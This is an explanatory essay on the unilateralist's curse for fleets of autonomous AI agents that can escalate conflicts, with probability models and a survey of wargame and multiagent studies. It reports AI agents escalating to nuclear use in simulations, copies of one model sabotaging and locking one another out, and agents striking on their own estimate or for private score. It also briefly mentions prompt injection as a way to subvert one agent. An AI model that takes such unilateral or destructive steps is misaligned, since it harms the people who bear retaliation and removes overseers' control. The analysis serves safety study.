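# Unilateral escalation by the most optimistic of many autonomous agents

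## When any one of many agents can start a fight

The unilateralist's curse is that a group takes harmful actions too often when any member can act alone on its own estimate of the action's value. The members' estimates differ, the member with the highest estimate acts, and the outcome affects the whole group. In a conflict, the action is an attack or a step towards one. The problem matters in practice because companies and governments now run large numbers of AI agents, and some of these agents guard things that other people attack. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each step.

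Suppose an electricity company runs nine AI agents, each guarding one of its regional control networks. A foreign group breaks into the company's systems, and each agent finds part of the intrusion in its own network's logs. Each agent has the tools and permission to counter-attack by breaking into the group's servers and wiping them. The group has ample means of hitting back and cannot tell the agents apart, so if any one of them strikes, the group will retaliate against all nine networks.

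Such a counter-attack is an escalation, a step that raises the level of force or hostility towards an opponent. Software engineers use the word differently, to mean passing a problem up to a human. The value of escalating, V, is its true net payoff to the group, which is what the company gains from disabling the servers minus what it loses to the retaliation. Suppose that V is −1, measured in days of normal service across the nine networks. The counter-attack would then leave the company one day worse off than if its agents had only repaired the damage. No agent knows V. Each has only an estimate of it, and the difference between that estimate and V is the agent's estimate error.

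Suppose the nine estimates, in days, are −2.4, −1.9, −1.6, −1.3, −1.1, −0.8, −0.5, −0.2 and +0.8. Their average is exactly −1, which is the true value. The eight agents with negative estimates leave the servers alone. The ninth, whose estimate is 1.8 days too high, expects a gain of 0.8 days and launches the counter-attack. This agent may be no less reliable than the others. Given logs from another intrusion, a different agent might well have the highest estimate.

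Escalating when V is negative is wrongful escalation, and failing to escalate when V is positive is missed escalation. Missed escalation is very unlikely under the company's arrangement, because all nine agents would have to underrate V badly at the same time.

The nine agents form a fleet, meaning many agents run by one owner, often copies of one model. If nine electricity companies ran one agent each, the agents would form a coalition, meaning that their owners share an interest but no common authority. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect agents with a common goal to appear in both forms, most probably where a single owner sets several agents to work on one task. They say the owner would likely do this because parts of the task have to happen in different places at once, because the whole problem is intractably complex for one agent, or so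 that the others can succeed if one fails. Giving nine agents the power to strike as backups for one another makes the company less likely to miss a needed strike, but it also creates nine chances of an unneeded one.

### Four conditions

The case has four features, and the problem needs all of them:

- Several agents are able to escalate.
- One agent's decision to escalate is enough. This arrangement is the any-one rule.
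- The result falls on the whole group, whoever acted.
- The agents' estimates of V differ.

A lone agent can also misjudge V, but only at its own rate of error. If the company required more than one agent's consent, the ninth agent could not have acted by itself. A rule that k of the n agents must approve before the group may escalate is a quorum (k of n), and the any-one rule is a quorum of one of nine. If the foreign group retaliated only against the network whose agent had struck, the mistake would not harm the other networks. If all nine agents had identical estimates, a mistaken strike would be no more likely than with one agent.

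The agents' estimates differ more when less of their error is shared. The correlation between their errors is the shared fraction of the error variance. Copies of one model plausibly share a good deal of their error, but they can still disagree. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out in a 2025 essay that current agents do not always give the same output for the same input. The company's nine agents also have different inputs, since each reads the logs of a different network.

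An agent is decisive when its choice changes what the group does, given what the others choose. The ninth agent was decisive because the other eight held back. If a second agent had also struck, neither would have been decisive, because either strike alone would have started the fight.

### Where the idea comes from

Three Oxford philosophers, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), named the problem and first stated it in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute. They later published a journal version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The principle of conformity is a rule of restraint for agents facing this problem.

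In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Each nation separately weighs the benefits against the drawbacks. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits are larger and goes ahead, lowering the earth's average temperature by almost a degree. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. That assumption also holds in the nine-agent case, where the servers and the retaliation are the same whichever agent acts.

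The 2016 article also describes a case from 1939, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it took to trigger it, which made an enormously powerful explosion possible. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues hesitate to call his decision a mistake, but they are more willing to use that word for the decision of Thomas Austin, a grazier, to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, partly for hunting.

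The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to calling the effect a "curse". It cites the many advances that began with one person defying the rest, and points out that the 2013 paper discussed Galileo as an awkward example while the 2016 article left him out. This argument is about how often V is positive. It doesn't refute the mechanism, because the any-one rule harms a group only when V is negative and serves it very well when V is positive. Extending the objection to escalation would require showing that V is positive for most of the attacks a lone agent would launch against its peers' judgement, and Galileo's example does little to show that.

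The idea comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several oil companies bid for drilling rights to one stretch of seabed. The oil is worth the same to all of them, say $10 million, but nobody knows how much there is, and the companies' estimates run from $5 million to $20 million. If each company bids about what it thinks the field is worth, the one with the $20 million estimate wins and overpays, even though the average estimate may have been accurate. The overpayment tends to grow with the number of bidders, because the highest of many guesses tends to lie further above the truth than the highest of a few. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the effect in 1971 to explain why firms kept earning so little on offshore leases. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong's reply to the 2016 article (Armstrong, 2016), opens by giving the other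 participants' estimates as the reason a winner should worry. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimate.

The two curses have the same structure, but the parties have different aims. A bidder seeks its own gain, while the agents in the unilateralist's curse all seek the common good, and each acts only if it judges that acting will benefit the group. This changes who an error harms. An oil company that overpays harms itself and not the rivals it outbid, so it has a strong reason to learn caution. The ninth agent's error harms the other eight networks as much as its own. But agents with the same preferences gain nothing by lying to one another, as Hammond and colleagues observe, so the nine agents could trust one another's estimates in a way that rival bidders cannot.

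The curse also does not depend on a general bias towards action. The model in both papers gives the agents symmetric random errors, so each agent's estimate is as likely to fall below V as above it. In an endnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues add that optimism shared across the group would raise the risk further, but that this is separate from the curse, since even a single optimistic agent would then be liable to act wrongly. The SIPRI essay describes how such a bias might arise. If two states deploy cyber agents against each other, the defensive agents may learn that active defence protects a network better than passive defence, the offensive agents may learn that more aggressive attacks get through, and each side may drive the other to escalate. Agents trained this way would share a bias towards aggression, so even one deployed alone would be dangerous.

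### Selfish and compromised members

To an outside observer, the ninth agent's strike looks the same as two other failures. In both, one member attacks and the rest do not, but the attack does not result from an honest mistake about V.

A member may also escalate for private gain. If the company scored each agent only on the uptime of its own network, and the intruder were hitting network four hardest, a counter-attack would relieve network four but bring retaliation on all nine. Agent four could correctly estimate V at −1 and still strike, because its own score would rise. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same objective still fail to achieve it, from conflict, where their objectives differ. The original nine-agent case is miscoordination, even though it involves an attack, because the fight is between the company and the intruder, not among the agents.

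A small driving experiment in the same work shows that agents can fail together even when they share an objective and none has a selfish motive. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which call for yielding to the right, and another on Indian rules, which call for yielding to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. They failed because their conventions clashed, not because their estimates differed, so the result doesn't measure the size of the unilateralist's curse.

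A member may also be malicious or compromised. According to the SIPRI essay, hostile actors are highly likely to try to subvert the exchanges between agents, for instance by prompt injection (planting instructions in material an agent reads). Someone who wanted the electricity company at war with the foreign group could use this method, and the any-one rule would make it easier because they would need to subvert only one of the nine agents.

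Telling an agent the true value of V distinguishes honest error from the other two failures. An honestly mistaken agent will then stand down, but agent four will not, and neither will an agent that takes its orders from an intruder. Pooling estimates can therefore help with honest error but does little against selfishness, which calls for different incentives, or subversion, which calls for better security. Forged logs are an intermediate case. An agent that reads them is sincere and would stand down on learning V, but its error is not random because an enemy chose its direction.

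### Where such groups exist or are planned

Cyber defence comes nearest to the nine-agent case. In 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) laid out plans for a national system called Cyber Shield. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, federated agents would run national-level operations under the control of individual organisations and communicate securely with one another. This arrangement is close to a coalition, and Computer Weekly reported that the agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes the task as finding and fixing weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and letting the agents strike back would be a large further step.

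Technical skill is no longer much of a barrier to that step. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a study for the think tank Carnegie Europe, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all thirty-two steps of a simulated network intrusion. The model struggled against a hardened network with active defenders.

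Whether the any-one rule applies to such agents depends on how people oversee them. NCSC guidance, as DIGIT reported it, distinguishes systems in which people approve each action beforehand, systems in which people watch and can intervene, and systems that run without human review. Prior approval takes the final decision away from the agent, but it does not always remove the problem. If each of the nine agents answered to a different duty officer, and any officer could approve a strike, the officer with the highest estimate would decide for the company.

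Armed forces are buying autonomous machines in large numbers. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that drone swarms have already fought in the Middle East and in the Russia-Ukraine war, and that US defense secretary Pete Hegseth plans a command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the American forces. A memo of 30 November 2026, obtained by Vincent and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability. The announcement and the memo deal with organisation, purchasing and careers, and neither authorises a drone to start hostilities by itself.

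Some shared software systems already hold very large numbers of agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gained more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that about 17,000 people ran them, an average of nearly ninety each. A misconfigured database then exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, the credentials a program uses to prove its identity. Although the agents were there to post and debate rather than to defend anything, Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude from the episode that identity and accountability become much harder to trace when a few people act through many machines. An opponent who cannot trace an attack to one agent has little choice but to blame the whole fleet.

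## Why the highest estimate decides for the group

The nine agents' strike was likely. Their estimate errors have a spread of about one day, and nine independent agents of that accuracy would launch a counter-attack worth −1 in about four cases out of five. An agent deciding alone would launch it in about one case out of six. The difference comes entirely from the any-one rule.

### The chance that at least one agent acts

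In the model from Bostrom and colleagues, N agents make estimates with independent errors, and each agent acts if its own estimate is above zero. Each takes its estimate at face value, though the forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* proves that fully rational agents with a common aim would not.

If V is −1, an agent's estimate is above zero only when its error is greater than +1. In general the error has to be greater than −V, which is a positive number when V is negative. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. An agent then holds back with probability F(−V), and it acts wrongly with probability

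p = 1 − F(−V).

The group holds back only if every agent does. Because the errors are independent, the chance of that is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one agent acts, so the probability of wrongful escalation is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Calculating P requires assuming a distribution for the errors. Bostrom and colleagues use the normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of such errors lie within one standard deviation of zero. If the standard deviation is one day, as it roughly is in the electricity company's case, and V = −1, then F(1) is 0.841, so a lone agent acts with probability 0.159. For nine agents, 0.841 to the ninth power is 0.211, so P is 0.789.

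The table gives P for three values of V. Its last column gives the average distance, in days, between V and the highest of the N estimates.

| Agents (N) | P at V = −1 | P at V = −2 | P at V = −3 | Average excess of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% | 1.16 |
| 9 | 79% | 19% | 1.2% | 1.49 |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% | 1.54 |
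| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% | 1.87 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% | 2.51 |

Bostrom and colleagues write that P passes 50% at four agents when V is −1. With four agents P is actually 49.9%, so it takes five to pass 50%.

The low figures for V = −3 depend heavily on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. At V = −5, even a group of a hundred agents would strike only about three times in 100,000. But if each agent also has a 1% chance of misreading its logs so badly that any counter-attack looks worthwhile, the chance of a strike is at least 9% for nine agents and 63% for a hundred, however disastrous the strike would be. An owner who knows only how accurate the agents usually are cannot rule out such misreadings.

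An endnote to the working paper by Bostrom and colleagues proves that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and V is further below zero than that limit, in which case nobody ever acts. For example, if no agent could overrate a strike by more than a day and a half, no agent would launch a strike worth −2, however many agents there were.

### How an unbiased group comes to act like a biased one

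Because the highest estimate settles the matter, the group behaves like a single decision-maker whose error is always the largest of the N errors.

The average size of that largest error is

N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability of an error below x. Any of the N agents may be the highest, which accounts for the N in front. That agent has error x, and the other N − 1 all have smaller ones. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the average distance from the lowest of N draws to the highest: 2.326 for five, 3.078 for ten and 5.015 for a hundred. The curve is symmetric, so the highest draw lies on average as far above the centre as the lowest lies below it, a step that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, spells out. Halving the distances gives the 1.16, 1.54 and 2.51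 in the table.

Each of the company's nine agents has an average error of zero, but the highest of their estimates decides what the company does, and that estimate is too high by an average of 1.49 days. Someone who saw only the company's strikes would conclude that it habitually overrated them by about a day and a half. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because none of them is biased.

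Pessimism in the individual agents can offset the effect, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in another endnote, but the right amount depends on N. If each of nine agents underrated strikes by about 1.45 days on average, the fleet would strike about half the time at V = 0, just like one unbiased agent. A hundred agents with the same pessimism would strike about half the time even at V = −1.

The same selection effect applies when a single analyst compares several options and picks the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, report that when three options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average, which is the average maximum of three normal errors. For AI agents with a choice of weapons, the effect could operate across both agents and options. Suppose each of the nine agents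 can wipe the servers, jam them or leak their contents, and each of these is worth −1. If the errors are independent across options as well as agents, there are 27 estimates, any of which can start the fight, and P rises from 79% to 99%. In practice, an agent that overrates one attack probably overrates the others too, so the true probability would lie between these two figures.

### Slow growth in the estimate, fast growth in the risk

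The highest estimate rises slowly with the number of agents because the bell curve thins out quickly. Going from ten agents to a hundred adds about 0.97 days to the average excess, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only about 0.73. The chance of an error greater than x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and the largest of N errors tends to lie near the level that only one error in N exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.

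This rough answer is also an upper bound. An appendix to *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the average maximum of N normal errors with standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 ln N), even if the errors are correlated. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of δ times each error. Taking averages gives a bound of (ln N)/δ + σ²δ/2, which is smallest when δ is √(2 ln N)/σ. For a hundred agents, the bound is 3.03 days. A correction term in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) lowers this to 2.56, close to the exact value of 2.51.

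The risk grows much faster because it depends only on whether the highest estimate is above zero. At V = −2, the highest of five estimates averages −0.84 and the highest of a hundred averages +0.51, a rise of only 1.35 days. But the highest of a hundred estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.43 days, so it is usually above zero, and P rises from 11% to 90%. While p is small, each extra agent adds nearly its whole chance of error to the group's. For example, ten agents with a 2.3% chance each give the group a 21% chance.

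Larger fleets also make more harmful mistakes. The expected loss is the size of V multiplied by P. For one agent, it never exceeds 0.17 days, because a single agent seldom launches a strike that would do much harm. For nine agents, it peaks at 0.80 days, when V is near −1.1, and for a hundred, it peaks at 1.8 days, when V is near −2.

Thaler (1988) points out that extra rivals in an auction also give a bidder a reason to bid higher, because it must outbid more of them to win. A larger fleet gives each agent a reason only for caution, because none of them gains from being the one that strikes.

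### When escalation is the right choice

In the same model, nine agents rarely miss the opportunity when V is positive. At V = +1, a lone agent wrongly holds back 16% of the time, while nine agents all hold back about once in 16 million cases. Even at V = +0.1, where a lone agent is barely better than a coin toss, all nine hold back only about once in a thousand cases.

The claim that the curse is mostly good depends on how often V is positive, and the model can be used to estimate roughly how often it would need to be. Suppose every intrusion calls for a strike worth either +1 or −1, and the company can either let any of its nine agents strike or name one agent to decide and disarm the others. Letting any agent strike saves the 16% of good strikes that the lone agent would miss, but it raises the rate of bad ones from 16% to 79%. It does better on average only if more than about 80% of the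 possible strikes are good. If half are good, the company gains an average of 0.34 days per intrusion with the lone agent but only 0.11 with all nine, even though the nine have eight more sets of logs and eight more judgements between them.

### Repeated choices

Bostrom and colleagues expect too many initiatives when such situations recur. How quickly the risk builds up depends on whether the agents' errors are new each time. Suppose the company suffers one intrusion a month, and a strike is worth −2 each time. With new errors every month, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 19% in the first month and 92% over the year. Twelve decisions by nine agents carry the same risk as one decision by 108. If each agent's error persists, perhaps because it has a fixed misconception about the intruders' ability to hit back, the chance stays at 19% over the year, because the fleet either strikes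 every month or never does.

Agents can also keep reconsidering the same opportunity. An agent that holds back can still attack later, but it cannot restore the servers once it has wiped them. If it re-estimates V every hour, it has twenty-four chances a day to find a reason to attack. These chances are not independent, since most of the logs stay the same from hour to hour, but the risk of an eventual attack still only goes up with each one. Reversible actions are less dangerous, although Bostrom and colleagues warn that undoing them wastes resources and that agents who disagree may keep reversing each other's actions.

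### Unequal accuracy

So far all the agents have been equally accurate. If their accuracy differs, the least accurate one acts most often. Suppose eight of the nine agents have errors with a standard deviation of half a day and the ninth has errors with a standard deviation of two days. All nine are still right on average. At V = −1, each accurate agent strikes 2.3% of the time and the noisy one 31%, almost twice as often as the other eight together. At V = −2, the noisy agent strikes 16% of the time and the other eight together about once in 4,000 cases, so nearly all of the fleet's serious mistakes would come from the noisy agent.

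The noisy agent also produces more very low estimates than the others, but these don't make a strike more likely, because an agent that strongly opposes a strike holds back just like one that mildly opposes it.

An agent's estimate may be noisy because the agent has seen less evidence. Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* traces centuries of damaging errors to ignorance of a result that Abraham de Moivre published in 1730. He showed that the standard deviation of a total grows only with the square root of the sample size, which means that the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root. If agents judge an intrusion by averaging over independent log entries, an agent with a quarter as many entries will typically make errors twice as large. Strikes would therefore tend to come from the agents guarding the smallest or quietest networks, because those agents have the least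 evidence about the intruder. An agent could avoid this by trusting its estimate less when it has few log entries, but the agents in the model don't make that adjustment.

### The same opinions under Condorcet's rule

A group with scattered opinions can also be very reliable. The classic result is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Bostrom and colleagues, who state the theorem in terms of the group's average estimate, describe the curse as in a sense its obverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the exact version, which concerns a majority vote between two options. Suppose that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid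 ties) and approaches certainty.

The nine agents meet these conditions. At V = −1, each has an 84% chance of correctly judging that a strike would do harm. If they followed a majority vote, they would strike wrongly 0.7% of the time. Under the any-one rule, with the same estimates, they strike wrongly 79% of the time. With five agents the figures are 3% and 58%, so adding agents makes a wrong strike less likely under majority voting but more likely under the any-one rule.

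A majority favours striking exactly when the middle estimate is above zero. In the company's case the middle estimate was −1.1, very close to the truth. Estimates that are too high and too low offset each other around the middle, and at least five of the nine agents would have to overrate the strike by more than a day to push the middle estimate above zero. Low estimates from other agents do not offset the error in the highest estimate.

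Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907) analyzes 787 people's guesses at the dressed weight of a slaughtered ox. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.8%. Galton's table of the guesses, reproduced in *Statistical Investigations*, puts the 95th centile at 1,293 pounds, so about forty people guessed at least 95 pounds too high. Suppose the 787 had shared a fund, and the ox was worth buying only if its dressed weight was more than 1,290 pounds. A majority vote would have rejected the purchase, but if any one of them could have bought the ox with the shared money, about forty would have been ready to do so.

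Independence matters to both results, and agents can lack it even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence and shared ways of thinking among the common causes that make voters go wrong together. Correlated errors make a majority less reliable because they no longer cancel out, but they also make the any-one rule less dangerous.

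## How AI agents' judgements of escalation differ and agree

The any-one rule is most dangerous for a fleet of AI agents when the agents have a high average bias, a wide spread and little shared error. Average bias is how much the agents overrate escalation across many situations. Spread is how much their estimates of a single situation differ. Shared error is the part of the estimate error that all agents have in common, for instance because the electricity company's nine agents run on one model that misjudges this particular intruder. Researchers have measured something close to each of these, mostly in simulated nuclear crises and question-answering tests.

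### Bias towards escalation

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) ran wargames in which language models played national governments. All five models escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the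 models saw them described in words, without numerical severity ratings. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one and told only the side that had made the move.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the simulation's accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options that involved conceding something to the opponent.

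The 95% figure includes every game in which either side used the weapons. GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. So even with two players, the rate per game is higher than any one player's rate.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when games had a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17% of the open-ended games. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. If the deadlines were responsible, an owner who tested its agents without time pressure could badly underestimate their bias in a crisis. A deadline would also affect every agent in the fleet at once.

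*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) objects to treating games between language models as wargames. Panda and Reddie argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game without human players provides evidence about language models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what governments will do, but it does not weaken those results as evidence about AI agents, which is how Payne mainly presents them.

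Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn a distorted picture from their training texts, an explanation they call plausible rather than proven. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and has much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. If the explanation is right, models from different companies would share much of the bias, since they learn from many of the same texts. League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed nations, and say in the headline of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that they don't know the cause.

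In later tests, the measured rate of escalation varied widely with the setting. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios, varying the wording and the country the model advised. Each model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers, but actual use in under 2%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition, including when their side was about to win anyway.

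GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and launched in at least 93% of runs in each of Touchent's conditions. The tasks differed greatly, since Payne and Touchent gave the model a contest to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and offered diplomacy-friendly options with no score attached. No single number describes this model's bias, so an owner would have to measure it on the decisions their own agents will face.

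None of these rates measures bias in the strict sense, because an agent that escalates often is biased only if it overestimates the value of escalation, and that true value, V, is not known from the rates. In Touchent's game, launching always won under the rules, so a model that launched had judged the payoffs correctly, whatever the ethics of launching. Jensen and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers and did not have human experts answer the same questions. They cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts, which suggests a bias relative to people but not relative to V.

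In the model of the nine agents, a bias that overrates every strike by half a day has the same effect as raising V by half a day. At V = −1, this bias would raise a lone agent's chance of a wrongful strike from 16% to 31%, and the chance for nine independent agents from 79% to 96%.

### Spread between copies of one model

Copies of one model can disagree even when their prompts contain the same words. Jensen and colleagues gave every prompt to each model five times, shuffling the order of the answer options. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

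These repeated runs allow a rough estimate of how often five copies of DeepSeek would choose a nuclear option under the any-one rule. A single run chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use a little over 20% of the time. On 42% of prompts, some of the five runs chose a nuclear option and others did not, and these prompts accounted for 78% of the model's nuclear answers. The rest came from prompts on which all five runs chose a nuclear option, which must be roughly 5% of the total. At least one of the five copies therefore chose a nuclear option on about 47% of prompts, more than twice the rate for one copy. The figure would be about 69% for five independent agents with the same average rate, and about 21% for five identical ones.

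A model can be consistent in its judgements and still escalate often. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often. GPT-5.2 was a more extreme case in Touchent's results, launching in all thirty English-language runs of each scenario. The judgements of a fleet of such agents would have almost no spread, and the any-one rule would add little to the risk of war because a single agent would already start one.

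Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in Touchent's game. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs. If nine copies faced that prompt and each could launch alone, the chance of at least one launch would be 99%. The launch rate fell to zero when Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese, and rose to 93% when he kept the prompt in English but told the model to write all its analysis in English. In a fleet, small differences in wording between agents could therefore add to the spread of their estimates, while a change to their shared instructions would shift all the estimates at once.

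Some of the disagreement comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the wargame of Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing eight nations for fourteen simulated days. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score per nation from 6.37 to 3.33 and narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. A short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the average further, to 2.76. They tested only this model and ran each version ten times, so the reductions may not be the same size in larger models. Lowering the temperature cannot remove disagreement that comes from agents reading different logs.

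Copies of one model can disagree much more when they have different tasks. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model worked on the same software system for four hours. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work.

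Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes per model and sorted them by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. When an episode ended by force or passivity, identical copies finished in opposite roles, with one pressing on and the others shut out or giving up.

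Classifying an episode by its final outcome can hide an earlier escalation. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before the agents undid the lockout and agreed a truce. Anthropic counted these episodes as truces. Colleagues on a shared system can repair that kind of damage, but the foreign group in the electricity company's case would probably have retaliated before any of the nine agents could apologise.

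### Reading a single agent's score for a fleet

Developers usually test one agent at a time and report how often it does something harmful. Suppose an agent launches an unjustified counter-attack in 1% of test cases. If a hundred agents with that rate each decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will attack.

An agent that attacks in 1% of test situations may have a 1% chance of attacking in every situation, or it may always attack in one situation out of a hundred and never in the others. A test that gives the agent each situation once cannot distinguish these cases. But if a hundred copies faced one situation together, at least one would attack 63% of the time in the first case and 1% of the time in the second.

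Repeating each situation many times shows which case is closer to the truth. If an agent attacks with probability p in a particular situation, then N copies given the same input produce at least one attack with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Averaging this probability over the situations gives the fleet's rate. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) argues that samples from one model are correlated on ordinary reasoning problems because some problems are harder than others. For any given problem, the samples are independent draws. Copies of a model therefore share errors largely because some situations mislead the model more than others.

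A short test can also miss an agent's tendency to launch. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in Touchent's thirty English runs of the scenario in which its side was winning. But an agent with a true launch rate as high as 9.5% would get through thirty runs without launching about one time in twenty. If nine independent agents each had that rate, at least one would launch 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about three hundred runs without a launch, and at a rate of 1% there is still a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent agents would launch.

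### Shared error

Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would act differently. When thirty agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, eighteen gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

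These examples show strong common habits, but they don't measure how often agents misjudge the same fight. They also describe what most of the agents did. Twelve of the thirty agents did not pick the popular name, and under the any-one rule a single agent outside the majority can determine what a fleet does.

Researchers have measured shared mistakes mainly in different models answering factual questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that shared errors may make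 up a larger part of all errors as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also asked twenty models to rate how well job applicants fitted a job. This is closer to estimating V than choosing between fixed options is, because the answer is a number. For typical pairs of models from different companies, deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions about real events from a forecasting site. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters.

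Both correlations probably overstate how alike the models' judgements are. Two forecasters who each give an event a 60% chance make the same error when it doesn't happen, even if 60% was the right estimate. Mistakes in the human ratings of job applicants would likewise appear as errors shared by every model. The forecasting models are also old.

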